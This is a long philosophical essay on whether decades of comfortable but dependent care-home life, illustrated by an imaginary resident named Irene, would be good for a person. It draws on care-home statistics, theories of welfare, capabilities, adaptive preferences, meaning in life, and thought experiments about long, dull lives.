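# Guaranteed comfort and autonomy: whether a long life in comfortable institutional care is a good future

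## What the question asks: institutional care, welfare and autonomy

Institutional care means living long-term in a place, such as a nursing home, that provides housing, meals, supervision and personal care. Most people enter nursing homes old and ill, and public debate is mostly about making the homes safer, kinder or cheaper. A more general question is whether a very long life in good institutional care would be a good life if the person were comfortable but other people made most of their decisions.

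Irene is an imaginary resident of a care home. She is 80, clear-headed and free of pain, and she can expect to live many more decades because the case assumes whatever medicine that requires. Her room is warm and looks onto a garden. Breakfast is at eight, a film or a singer is at three, and she has a bath on Tuesdays and Fridays. The food is good. Staff choose the menu, the entertainment, her doctor and the hour when the lights go down. They also manage her money and set the visiting times. Irene chooses her pudding and her chair. When asked, she says she is content. The example does not yet specify how she came to live there or whether she could leave, because only some of the questions about her depend on those facts.

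Hardly any real resident resembles Irene. That matters, because much of the evidence about lives like hers comes from real homes.

### Who lives in care homes, and for how long

The United States has two main kinds of institution for old people. One is the nursing home, which provides medical care and help with washing, dressing and eating. KFF's *A Look at Nursing Facility Characteristics in 2025* (2025), a data note from an American health policy organisation, reports 14,742 federally certified homes with about 1.24 million residents in July 2025. Residents get an average of 3.85 hours of nursing care a day, including 2.3 hours from aides, who do most of the washing and dressing, and 0.68 hours from registered nurses.

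Assisted living offers housing, meals and personal care, with less nursing than a nursing home. Federal statisticians group it with similar residences as "residential care communities". For 2025, the National Center for Health Statistics' *Long-Term Care Providers and Services Users in the United States* estimates 31,415 communities with about a million residents. Of these communities, 42% have four to ten beds, and fewer than half have a registered nurse on payroll or contract. Two-thirds of the residents are women, 46% are 85 or older, and about 37% have a diagnosis of dementia. While 59% need help to bathe and 53% need help to walk, only about 20% need help to eat. Nearly a quarter had fallen in the previous 90 days. *Residential Care Community Resident Characteristics* (Melekin, Sengupta and Caffrey, 2024) reports that almost two-thirds of residents in 2022 needed help with three or more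 everyday activities.

Bom, Bakx and Rellstab (2022), in *Well-being right before and after a permanent nursing home admission*, cite estimates that 56% of Americans in their late fifties and 52% of Dutch people aged 70 will enter a nursing home at some point. But a stay can be brief. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, covers up to 100 days of skilled nursing after a hospital stay. The philosopher George Agich, in *Dependence and Autonomy in Old Age* (2003), distinguishes nursing homes where people recover from those where they remain, although the two kinds sometimes share a building.

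Long stays are much rarer than admissions. *Long-Term Services and Supports for Older Americans* (2022), a report by the US health department's planning office (ASPE), projects the future care of Americans turning 65 between 2021 and 2025. About 45% will use some paid long-term care for a serious disability, including 24% who will use it for less than a year in total and only about 4% who will use it for at least five years. The average person will have a serious disability for 3.1 years and receive paid care for 0.8 of those years, with relatives and friends providing care for most of the remaining time. The paid-care totals include help at home, so the average time in an institution must be shorter.

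### Where real care departs from the imagined case

Irene has decades ahead of her. Real residents are usually near death, and nearer to it than other people of their age. In ONS's *Life expectancy in care homes, England and Wales* (2023), the British statistics office compared care home residents with everyone else over the year from March 2021:

| Group | Remaining years, care home residents | Remaining years, other people | Death rate of residents relative to others |
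|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 65–69 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 13.3 times |
| Women aged 90 and over | 2.9 | 6.9 | 2.4 times |
| Men aged 65–69 | 6.3 | 20.2 | 9.4 times |
| Men aged 90 and over | 2.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 times |

These figures are the years of life left to people already living in a home, not their length of stay. The gap is widest among the youngest residents, probably because people who enter a home in their sixties tend to have illnesses that shorten life. The table does not measure the effect of living in a home. Bom and colleagues' comparison leaves out people who died within a year of admission, who were about 30% of those admitted to Dutch nursing homes in the period studied.

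The same economists point out that well-being falls as death approaches, wherever a person lives, and that for many people this decline coincides with a nursing home stay. Families and researchers can then blame the home for a decline that the last year of life would have brought anyway. People in poor health and with few friends or relatives are also more likely to move in, so a simple comparison between residents and their neighbours at home mixes the effect of the institution with the reasons for entering it.

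Irene's home has enough staff by stipulation, but real homes may not. AARP's *Nursing Home Quality and Safety Dashboard* shows that American nursing homes provided 3.9 nursing hours per resident a day from July to September 2026, a figure that has barely changed lately. Standards for adequate staffing differ. The advocacy group NursingHome411 (2026) puts the need at 4.94 hours, given how ill residents are, and finds that 87% of homes fall below the level their own residents require. KFF reports that 27% of American nursing homes are cited over an inspection cycle for actual harm to a resident or for putting one in immediate jeopardy, up from 17% in 2015, though stricter oversight may explain part of the rise.

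A 2024 federal rule would have set a lower standard of 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident a day, including 2.45 from aides, and required a registered nurse on site around the clock. The average home meets the total but not the figure for aides, and only 19% of homes met all the requirements when the rule passed. Congress suspended the rule until late 2034, and two courts struck down its main provisions. CMS, which wrote the rule, then withdrew it from February 2026. Its *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) cites nurse shortages and the risk that rural and tribal homes would close. The older requirement, a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day, is back in force. In assisted living, 35% of communities told the National Center for Health Statistics that they had been short-staffed at least sometimes in the past year. This is probably an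 underestimate, since managers were reporting on their own communities.

All this limits what we can learn about Irene from real residents. If a survey found them miserable, the cause might be illness, approaching death or a long wait for help to reach the toilet, none of which applies to her. Finding them happy would not settle her case either, because few residents stay long enough to show whether contentment lasts for decades, and some may have adjusted their wants to fit what the home offers. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it by adjusting to poor options.

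### Welfare, autonomy and control by others

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. A life can be useful or admirable and still go badly for that person. Comfort is clearly relevant to welfare, but theories of welfare differ on whether it is the only thing that matters.

Autonomy is harder to define. Agich lists the senses that philosophers and ethicists have given it, among them liberty, self-rule, dignity, responsibility and self-knowledge, and doubts that they share a core. Agich proposes taking the meaning from the setting and the practical purpose. For Irene, the useful sense is directing her own life by her own decisions, with real options to choose from. Choosing a pudding is a decision, perhaps a pleasant one, but it gives her no say in where she lives, whom she sees or what she does all day.

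This sense of autonomy deliberately leaves out independence. Agich sees a paradox in how people usually talk about autonomy in long-term care. They prize independence and rational choice, but people need this care because illness has taken away some of one or both. If autonomy meant independence, everyone who needed help putting on a shirt would have lost it. Agich connects that conclusion with an attitude called counterdependence, which treats any reliance on others as degrading submission.

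The ethicist Bart Collopy avoids this difficulty by distinguishing decisional autonomy, the ability to decide what happens, from executional autonomy, the ability to carry it out oneself. This is one of six polarities he described within the concept of autonomy in 1988, when he argued that conflicts over autonomy in long-term care can start with the concept itself. A woman with bad arthritis may be unable to button a blouse but still able to decide which blouse to wear, when to get up and whether the stairs are worth the risk. An article in Health Care Ethics USA, a journal of the Catholic Health Association, describes patients like her as among the greatest challenges for caregivers, since their decisions have no effect unless someone else acts on them.

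Irene, by contrast, could carry out almost any decision she made, but staff decide for her. Many care home residents have lost executional autonomy, and dementia has damaged decisional autonomy in many of them too. The question is about a healthy, lucid person who has given up only her decisions, and such people are rare in care homes.

Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good. The home is being paternalistic if it stops Irene from walking to the shop because she might fall. If it fixes her bath days to suit the staff rota, she also loses a choice, but not for her own good, so an argument that excuses the walking ban would not excuse the fixed bath days. Real homes have both kinds of rule, and one rule can serve both purposes.

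In 1961 the sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "total institution" for a place where people sleep, eat and spend their days under one authority and one schedule. Agich puts nursing homes in this class alongside barracks, mental hospitals, prisons and nunneries, and Bom and colleagues apply the term to Dutch nursing homes. A woman can choose to enter a nunnery, so the term describes how a place runs, not whether its residents were forced to enter. It fits some homes better than others. It may not apply to a resident of a six-bed house who goes out every afternoon, but it usually applies to a resident of a dementia unit. Among American assisted living communities that have a dementia unit or serve only people with dementia, about 87% of those that reported whether they lock their exit doors said they do.

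### Four questions about one life

Arguments about a life like Irene's tend to treat at least four separate questions as one. A person could consistently answer yes to some and no to others.

1. Is the life good for her?
2. Is it better for her than a shorter, freer life?
3. May others impose it on her?
4. Would it be good as the general condition of humanity?

Whether the life is good for Irene depends partly on what welfare is, and no survey can settle that. Theories of welfare identify which facts count, such as her pleasures, whether she gets what she wants, or what she achieves and whom she loves. In thought experiments, people can then set aside illness and bad staffing and judge what remains, although they may be poor judges of decades they have never lived. Surveys and observation show how residents feel and how they fill their days. Experiments inside care homes can test the effect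 of choice in a way that surveys cannot. When researchers give one group of residents more choice than a similar group, illness and nearness to death should be about equal in both, so a difference in mood or health is evidence about choice. These experiments usually involve small choices and short periods.

Sixty years in the home could be good for Irene but still worse than an alternative, perhaps ten years in her own flat, where she would have her own key but also a fair chance of breaking a hip. Comparing the two requires a theory of welfare to determine how many comfortable years make up for the loss of a free one. Surveys show what people say they would trade, but people who have never lived in a home may predict badly what it would be like. Studies that compare similar people just before and just after admission give better evidence of the effects of moving in. However, they compare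 a nursing home with home care near the end of life, and neither is the life Irene would have had in her flat.

Even if the sixty years were clearly better for Irene, it would not follow that her children or the state could put her in care against her will. Arguments about paternalism address whether they could, and these depend on her ability to understand the decision, the risks to other people and anything she agreed to earlier. Dementia makes those facts hard to establish. Evidence that residents come to like a home is relevant to their welfare, but it does not show that they consented to living there. If Irene moved in freely, knowing what she was giving up, nobody has imposed anything on her, though one can still ask whether she chose well.

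The available evidence bears least directly on the question about humanity. Irene's home, like every real one, has people outside it. Inspectors visit, relatives complain, legislators pass and repeal staffing rules, and aides go home after their shifts. If everyone lived as she does, no human would be left to do these things, and the residents would depend on whatever ran the institution. Studies of care robots and monitoring can show what changes when machines take over part of the care, and research on people who have no necessary work can show how far a sense of purpose survives without it. Neither can settle the question of power, which is who would correct the managers' mistakes if everyone were a resident, and that question would remain even if every resident were as content as Irene.

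## What theories of welfare say about a comfortable dependent life

Irene says she is content, and she has no reason to lie. How far this shows that her life is going well depends on the theory of welfare. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three families, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Hedonists think welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think it includes things such as knowledge or friendship, which are good for a person beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

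### Pleasure and boredom

Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, valued pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are. Irene's pleasures are mild, but she has decades of them and almost no pain. Her total could easily exceed that of someone who ran her own life, went through two divorces, had a bad back and died at 75. On this view, autonomy affects welfare only through the pleasure or pain it brings, so choosing for herself would be good for Irene if it brought her more pleasure and bad for her if it mostly brought worry.

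A hedonist still can't judge Irene's welfare only from her answer when someone asks how she is. Boredom is unpleasant, and a resident who truthfully says she can't complain may still be bored for much of most days. Over sixty years, mild boredom adds up just as mild pleasure does.

There is some reason to expect boredom in a home like hers. Hedonists themselves point to a "paradox of hedonism": people get the most pleasure when they are not aiming at it. A reader enjoys a novel by getting lost in it, and people lose themselves more easily in things they think worth doing for their own sake. Residents may not feel that way about listening to a singer booked to fill the afternoon. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) describes feelings of fulfilment as the opposite of boredom and alienation, and separates them from other pleasures. Roller coasters and hot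 fudge sundaes can be intensely enjoyable, but someone with an endless supply of them might still feel that something was missing. The activities that do fulfil people, such as writing a book or nursing a sick friend, often bring stress and disappointment too. A home that removed every source of stress could remove these activities too.

So a hedonist can object to Irene's home only if she is bored. A better activities programme, or a harmless drug that made her afternoons pleasant, would remove the objection. John Stuart Mill tried to strengthen hedonism by ranking pleasures by quality as well as quantity, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of basic animal pleasure. His view would count against a home that offered only simple pleasures such as food, but not against one with a good library, even if staff decided everything else. Many philosophers think hedonism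 fails anyway, because of cases like Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people any experiences they like while cutting them off from the world.

### Getting what one wants

According to the simplest desire theory, how well a person is doing depends only on whether she has what she wants now. If the home provides everything Irene wants, the theory implies that she is doing very well. A version that adds up satisfied desires over a whole life has a similar implication, but Derek Parfit found a problem with it. Suppose a free and plentiful drug gave no pleasure but caused a strong desire for more of it every morning. Taking it would satisfy thousands of desires without making anyone's life better. A care home might unintentionally do something similar. If breakfast and the singer are the only events of the day, residents will come to look forward to them, and the home can then satisfy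 those desires on schedule for decades.

Desire theorists can avoid this by giving priority to "global" desires, which concern the shape of one's life as a whole. Whether the home is good for Irene then depends on what she wanted her life to be. If she ran a business for forty years and longed to hand every decision to somebody else, the home gives her what she wanted most. If she most wanted to grow old in her own flat, the home gives her comforts such as pudding instead. On this theory, autonomy is part of welfare only for people who want it for its own sake. For others, it is at most a means to other things they want.

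But people can want the wrong things through ignorance. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan, trained as a monk from early childhood, who turns down work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. A resident who had lived in a care home since her twenties would be in much the same position. Informed desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts.

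In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum examines at length Richard Brandt's view that a desire is rational if it survives repeated, clear reflection on the facts, with no pressure from authority and no reward or punishment attached to the answer. Irene would find it hard to reflect under those conditions, because the people best placed to tell her about other ways of living also choose her doctor and set her visiting times.

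Suppose Irene managed it and still preferred the home. John Rawls imagined a similar case, a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Anyone who judges welfare by informed desire has to accept that counting grass is best for her and that the home is best for Irene. On desire theories, a person also benefits only from the satisfaction of desires she actually has. If an informed Irene would want control of her money back but the real Irene doesn't, returning it does her no good on this view.

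Life satisfaction theorists hold instead that a person's welfare depends on how she judges her life as a whole. Irene judges hers favourably, so on these theories her life is good. L. W. Sumner, the best-known defender of such a theory, adds that the judgement must be informed and the person's own, not the product of manipulation or conditioning. Autonomy is then needed for her judgement to count, but it is not itself part of what makes her life good. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction theories are really global desire theories. If that is right, they also face the problem of the monk.

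### Objective goods and the use of one's abilities

Objective list theorists disagree about what belongs on the list. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposes positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Irene has plenty of positive emotion. She may have good relationships if her friends can come during visiting hours, but it is harder to see what she accomplishes.

Some philosophers, including James Griffin and Connie Rosati, put autonomy on the list because they think living one's own life, informed and reflectively, is good for a person whatever else it brings. If they are right, Irene's life lacks something important, however happy she is. That does not necessarily make her life bad, or worse than the alternative. Philosophers rarely assign weights to the items on such lists, and sixty extra years of music and friendship might make up for the lack of autonomy.

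Critics most often object that objective lists are elitist, because they imply that something can be good for Irene even if she neither wants nor enjoys it. One answer is a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them. On this view, managing her own affairs would be good for Irene, but only if she enjoyed or wanted it.

Perfectionists say things belong on the list because they develop human nature. The encyclopedia gives Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) as a recent example of a view that goes back to Aristotle, who thought the characteristic activity of human beings was the exercise of reason. Comparing doctors, deciding what to spend and planning next summer all exercise reason, and in Irene's home the staff do them for her. On a view like Aristotle's, autonomy matters because deciding things is one of the activities that make up a good life.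 A perfectionist would therefore judge the home harshly, and more so because Irene is clear-headed. The same rules would do much less harm to a resident whose dementia had already taken those abilities. A perfectionist would also object less if Irene spent her mornings learning Greek.

Rawls's "Aristotelian Principle" holds that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more the more developed and complex the abilities are. Someone who plays both chess and draughts well, for example, will usually prefer chess. Although the principle sounds like perfectionism, it is a generalisation about what people enjoy, so it supports the hedonist's worry about boredom. It gives no reason to think that unused abilities are bad for a person who doesn't miss them, and Rawls accepted that the grass-counter could be an exception. If Irene is another exception, only a perfectionist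 can still say that she is wasting her abilities.

### What Irene is able to do

*Grounding the right to live in the community* recounts how the economist Amartya Sen argued, in his 1979 lecture "Equality of what?", that income, needs and happiness were all poor measures of how people are doing. He proposed looking instead at what people are actually able to do and be. A person's "functionings" are the things she does or is, and her "capability" is the range of functionings she could really choose. In Sen's example, which Nussbaum (2011) repeats in *Creating Capabilities*, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the one who is fasting could eat.

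A guest at a seaside hotel who lets the staff plan her days might have the same breakfast as Irene at eight and hear the same singer at three. But the guest could skip the singer, invite her sister over at midnight or check out, and perhaps Irene couldn't. They have the same functionings but different capabilities. Economists have often valued a set of options by the best option in it. On that view, Irene loses nothing when someone removes options she would never have taken. Nussbaum rejects this because she thinks freedom is valuable in itself. She doesn't object to idleness, and counts lying peacefully in the grass as a functioning.

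Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a decent society must secure for everyone up to a threshold:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

Irene does well on life, health and probably play. She does badly on practical reason, which includes planning one's own life, and on control over her environment, which includes holding property. How she does on bodily integrity depends on whether she can leave, because it includes moving freely from place to place. Nussbaum does not allow a large amount of one capability to make up for a shortage of another. She says that someone whose religious freedom has been violated still has a complaint, even if that person is comfortable, well fed and secure. By this standard, no amount of comfort could make Irene's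 home acceptable.

That verdict is about justice, though, and Nussbaum deliberately doesn't offer a complete account of the quality of life. The home could be failing to give Irene what it owes her even while her life goes well for her. Sen does use capabilities to judge the quality of life, and on his view autonomy looks much more like a part of how well a person is doing. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes the approach as more a flexible framework than a precise theory of well-being, and it doesn't specify how many years of comfort would make up for a loss of autonomy.

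Nussbaum distinguishes "internal" capabilities, which are developed abilities such as being good with money, from "combined" capabilities, which are those abilities plus the circumstances in which one can use them. Irene has the ability but lacks the circumstances, and Nussbaum compares that kind of obstruction to imprisonment. She also notes that people can lose abilities they have no chance to use. The studies reviewed in *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* found that residents' capacities deteriorated after they moved in and that growing reliance on staff threatened their autonomy. Illness may explain much of the decline, but if disuse explains even a little of it, then over sixty years Irene could lose the ability to live elsewhere before she ever wanted to.

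Nussbaum proposes that a surrogate exercise some capabilities for people who cannot decide alone. This makes her list of capabilities usable in care homes, where many residents have dementia. Pirhonen (2015), in *Dignity and the Capabilities Approach in Long-Term Elderly Care*, compared the list with observations from a Finnish sheltered home and judged it a plausible basis for the ethics of care, because it draws attention to differences in what residents can do. *Human capabilities in advanced dementia* used the list to study four women in a nursing home in northern Sweden. Such work can show where a resident lacks opportunities, but it doesn't test whether having them would make her life better.

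### Does contentment count in full?

In practice, hedonists, desire theorists and life satisfaction theorists all depend on what Irene reports. Suppose she asked for her own front-door key when she arrived and staff kindly refused. A year later she says keys are a nuisance. Jon Elster named this kind of adjustment after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. People adjust without noticing, to avoid the pain of wanting what they can't have. Sen worried that a person who is ill, hungry and homeless can still score well on happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Robeyns, a philosopher who works on capabilities, explains that this is why Sen would not accept any theory on which a contented slave is living well.

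Nussbaum describes women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger and did not think of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme to raise awareness, they began to protest, demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were pleased with the changes and would not have gone back. A survey measuring only satisfaction might have recorded the programme as a failure. For the same reason, if care home residents complain more after learning their rights, that is poor evidence that their care has got worse.

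Yet people adapt all the time, and often they are right to. Nussbaum points out that children get over wanting to fly like birds, and that she once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Elster's account would make both adjustments suspect. Serene Khader therefore adds a standard outside the person's own mind. Under Khader's definition, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she would probably not have formed it in better ones (discussed by Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*).

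This works well for the women in Andhra Pradesh, since nobody thinks malnutrition is compatible with flourishing. It works less well for Irene, who is healthy, safe and well fed, because people disagree about whether someone can flourish without running her own life. Calling her contentment adaptive assumes that dependence is bad for her, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

Khader warns of three mistakes in such diagnoses, and each can also happen in a care home. One is to treat an outside constraint as a fact about someone's psychology. A resident who says she doesn't mind her bath day may simply know that there are only two aides. Another is to miss a trade-off, as when a woman gives up her garden so that her daughter can stop worrying. The third is to overlook a good life because it is unfamiliar, as a busy 45-year-old visitor might easily do. Robeyns also cites David Clark's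 finding, from development studies, that the evidence for widespread adaptation is limited and hard to interpret.

Philosophers of disability have made a similar complaint for longer. Many disabled people say their lives are good, and many other people assume they must be mistaken. Elizabeth Barnes defends the mere-difference view. Andrić and Wündisch (2015), who criticise this view in *Is It Bad to Be Disabled*, describe it as the claim that disability does not by itself make people worse off on balance. Where disabled people fare worse overall, the cause, on this view, is how society treats them. Disability can still involve particular losses. Barnes (2009), in *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, accepts that a disability can be a harm in a restricted sense without being a sub-optimal feature of a person. Barnes (2016) also insists that judging the lives of a marginalised group is different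 from judging other lives, because outsiders so readily get them wrong. Jessica Begon, in *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018), considers widespread mistrust of such groups a serious injustice, but accepts that people sometimes adapt to mistreatment and say they are satisfied.

This is a good reply to someone who reasons that he would hate to need help dressing, so a woman who needs it can't really be happy. It is a much weaker defence of Irene's home. Barnes's claim is about disability, whereas a rule that staff manage a resident's money is a way of treating people. On the mere-difference view, the harm comes from how disabled people are treated. The UN convention on disability rights also includes a right to live in the community. Irene knows better than anyone whether she enjoys her days, but she may not know whether she would enjoy different days more, especially if she has spent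 thirty years in the home and barely remembers the alternative.

Begon suggests that a preference can be rational and still be a bad guide to what someone is entitled to. Irene's indifference to having a key may be sensible, and an accurate guide to what would please her, but still be a poor reason for the home not to offer her one. Her contentment should probably count fully as evidence of how she feels, but less as evidence that nothing else would suit her better.

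Offering Irene the key could also help staff judge whether her contentment is adaptive. Elster thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances change, unlike preferences that come from learning and experience. If Irene started going out, her earlier indifference would look like an adaptive preference. If she didn't use the key, her contentment would be more believable, although she might also have lost the confidence to go out. Her answers may also depend on who asks. Nussbaum notes that women living under oppression often say one thing in front of those with power over them and another to people they trust, which is a reason for caution about surveys of resident satisfaction.

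### Meaning, and what a dependent person can do

Wolf thinks a life can be happy and morally decent and still lack meaning, which she regards as a separate way for a life to be good. In her view, meaning comes from loving something worth loving and being able to act on that love. It has a subjective side, because the person must care about something, and an objective side, because that thing must have value apart from the person's interest in it.

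Wolf takes her main example from Richard Taylor. The gods condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, and in Taylor's version they take pity and inject him with something that makes him love stone-rolling. Taylor thought this would make his life a very good one. Wolf disagrees, because his effort achieves nothing, and she suspects that he must now be either deluded or too dull to notice. She thinks it wouldn't help if the stone scared vultures away from a village, unless he cared about the village. She says much the same of people who spend their lives on crosswords or sudoku. A handout on MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) describes another of her examples, the Blob, who passes life in front of a television in "hazy passivity", and Irene at the three o'clock film is uncomfortably similar.

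The obvious objection is that somebody has to decide what is worth loving. Wolf admits that her answers are tentative. She notices that the examples that seem to fail are mostly useless or mechanical activities, but she offers no theory of value and no test. This lack is a weakness if a care home wants to judge which of its residents' hobbies are worthwhile. It matters less when asking what worthwhile things a dependent person could do, because some answers are hard to dispute.

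Wolf argues that looking after a single frail parent can make a life meaningful, so a project need not be large. Friendship is one such project. Irene could sit every evening with a frightened woman down the corridor, or teach an aide's son to read music. Neither takes money or much strength, and a resident too arthritic to hold a pen could still dictate letters or direct the planting of a flower bed. Fixed visiting times and a rule about staying in one's room after supper would hinder Irene more than arthritis does.

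Staff can't simply assign meaningful activity. Wolf says that pupils' experiences of community service required by their schools vary widely. Wolf's "alienated housewife" does valuable work all day but finds no meaning in it because she can't identify with it. Residents put on a rota to fold napkins might feel the same way.

Receiving care is a harder case. It can be pleasant, and Nussbaum's capability for emotions includes being able to love those who care for us and to feel gratitude. Being washed is not active engagement in Wolf's sense, but Irene's relationship with the aide who washes her might be, if she knows that the aide has an exam on Thursday and later asks how it went. The home would have to send the same aide each week for this to happen.

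The theories disagree most about contemplation. Plato's philosophers have to be made to stop contemplating the sun and go back into the cave to govern. Some recent philosophers think that conscious experience can be valuable for reasons other than pleasure. On that view, an attentive hour at the window might be good for Irene even if she did not especially enjoy it. Wolf says that passively recognising something's value is not enough for meaning, but that honouring or actively affirming it counts. A resident who prayed for an hour each morning, or who kept a record of the garden's birds for twenty years, would arguably meet that standard. Only liking the view would not be enough, even if it gave her a lot of pleasure.

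## Thought experiments about long, comfortable and passive lives

Some philosophers have imagined lives much longer and emptier than Irene's to test whether enough time can make up for a lack of almost everything else. In the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927), the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart described an "oyster-like" life, with very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He compared it with a million-year human life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure, and concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. *Oysters and Experience Machines* (Kraut, 2017) uses a more ordinary human life of about 85 or 90 years in the comparison.

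Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to Mill's *Utilitarianism*, presented the comparison as a choice. An angel offers a soul in heaven two possible lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success, travel and die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. The soul asks for Haydn's life, and the angel then offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

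### Adding up the years

Crisp uses the case against Bentham's hedonism, which counts only the duration and intensity of pleasure. Suppose each year of Haydn's life is worth 100 units and each year of the oyster's is worth 0.1. Haydn's 77 years come to 7,700 units. The oyster reaches that total after 77,000 years and then exceeds it. Giving the oyster's years a lower value only delays this, to 7.7 million years if each is worth 0.001 units. Crisp points out that many other theories have the same problem, because it arises whenever someone measures every good on a single scale.

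The oyster example is slightly distracting because people may dislike the idea of being an oyster more than they dislike a dull life. Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), avoids this problem by choosing between two futures for himself. He could live another 100 years of extremely high quality, the Century of Ecstasy, or live for ever in the Drab Eternity, where nothing bad happens and the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Each drab day would be barely worth living, but because the days never end, their total value has no limit, while the Century's value is finite. Parfit still prefers the Century and thinks it would be better for him.

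Irene's choice involves far smaller numbers. If ten free years in her flat were worth 100 units each, sixty years in the home would have the same total value if each were worth about 17. Many people who would refuse the Drab Eternity might accept that, especially as the home has friends and a garden. To reject it, they would have to think either that a year in the home is worth less than a sixth of a year in the flat, or that adding up years is the wrong way to compare lives.

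### Ways to resist the sum

Kraut sets out four ways to resist the conclusion that a long enough oyster life is better than a human one. One is that an oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts. It enjoys today and will enjoy tomorrow, but it can't care about the two together, so perhaps they have no combined value. David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), argued much the same about cows. This may answer the oyster case, but it doesn't help with the Drab Eternity or with Irene, who remembers last winter's singer and looks forward to the next one.

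Mild pleasure might also stop being good for the oyster once it has had enough. Or each year might just count for less than the one before. If the first year is worth 0.1 units and every later year is worth 99.9% of the previous one, the total never exceeds 100 units, the value of one year of Haydn's life. But the total is limited only if the decline is steep enough. If the second year is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much as the first, and so on, the total has no limit. The oyster then eventually overtakes Haydn, though the number of years this takes has more than 33,000 digits.

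It is hard to say why the value should fall at all. Crisp stipulates that the oyster enjoys its ten-millionth bask in the water as much as its first. Irene's fiftieth year in the home might likewise feel exactly like her fifth, and anyone who told her it was now worth much less to her would need to explain why.

Pain makes the difficulty worse. Suppose Irene has a week of toothache every year and the other 51 weeks are pleasant. If pleasant weeks keep losing value and toothache doesn't, then after enough decades each new year will make her life worse, although it feels the same as the years she was glad to have. We could avoid this conclusion by saying that toothache matters less and less too, but that is hard to believe if it hurts as much as ever.

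Kraut prefers an answer with roots in Plato and Aristotle, that some goods are of a higher order than others and enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. He says a student who writes many C papers is still a worse student than one who writes fewer A papers. Parfit holds a similar view about the Century of Ecstasy. Both views are close to that of Mill, who proposed asking people who know two pleasures well whether they would give up one for any quantity of the other.

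Crisp points out that, under Mill's test, the same pleasure can be higher than one pleasure and lower than another. He would not trade the taste of the cappuccino at one Oxford café for any amount of scratching an itch, but he would not trade reading philosophy for any amount of that cappuccino. Applying the test to Irene means asking whether anything she had in her flat is worth more to her than any number of years in the home. Running her own life might be, though having her own kettle probably isn't. She is qualified to answer because she has run her own life before.

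When sceptics ask what could explain the superiority of higher goods, Kraut replies that no explanation is needed, because it is self-evident to anyone who has experienced both higher and lower goods. But he has experienced great goods for only some decades and bland tastes only briefly, and the dispute is about experiences that last tens of thousands of years.

### A series of small trades

The "spectrum argument" is a problem for anyone who prefers Haydn's life. It starts with his 77 years, at 100 units of quality a year, and an offer to double the length of the life in return for a tenth of each year's quality. Most people would probably prefer 154 years at 90 units to 77 years at 100. The same offer is then repeated many times.

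| Trades made | Quality of each year | Length of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 77 years |
| 1 | 90 | 154 years |
| 2 | 81 | 308 years |
| 10 | 35 | 78,848 years |
| 66 | 0.1 | about 5.7 sextillion years |

The argument doesn't require anyone to multiply the columns. It has three steps:

1. Each life is better than the one before it, because it is twice as long and only a little worse at any moment.
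2. "Better than" is transitive: a life that beats a second life also beats every life that the second one beats.
3. So the last life is better than the first.

The last life is as dull as the oyster's. People who still think Haydn's is better must either say that at least one trade was a mistake or reject transitivity.

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, argues that cases like this give reason to doubt that "better than" is transitive. He and Stuart Rachels often use pain instead of pleasure. Two years of agony seem worse than one year of slightly more intense agony, and four years of slightly milder pain seem worse again. After 25 doublings, the series reaches about 33 million years of something like a hangnail. Yet the first year of agony seems worse than the hangnail. If "better than" is intransitive, Irene could accept a longer, duller life at every offer and then prefer her original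 life to the one she has reached, and no life in the series would be the best one for her to choose.

*Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* describes a flaw that Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve found in the original argument, which they compared to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. If the cuts in intensity keep shrinking, even an endless series of them might never reach the mild end of the scale. Making every cut the same proportion removes the problem. If each cut takes away a tenth of the remaining quality, 66 cuts bring the quality of a year down from 100 to just under 0.1.

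So perhaps one of the trades is a mistake, and someone who believes in higher goods has to find the one that gives up something irreplaceable. Parfit tries this with whole populations, imagining that the world loses Mozart's music in the first change and Haydn's in the next. But he recognizes that Haydn is very good, that other composers are not far below him, and so on down to muzak, so it is hard to claim that any one loss outweighs every possible gain. He admits that the view sometimes seems crazy to him.

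People who think later years count for less have an easier answer. On their view, doubling an already very long life adds little, and at some point it won't make up for losing a tenth of the quality. That point depends on how fast the years lose value, which nobody knows. They also still have to answer the toothache example.

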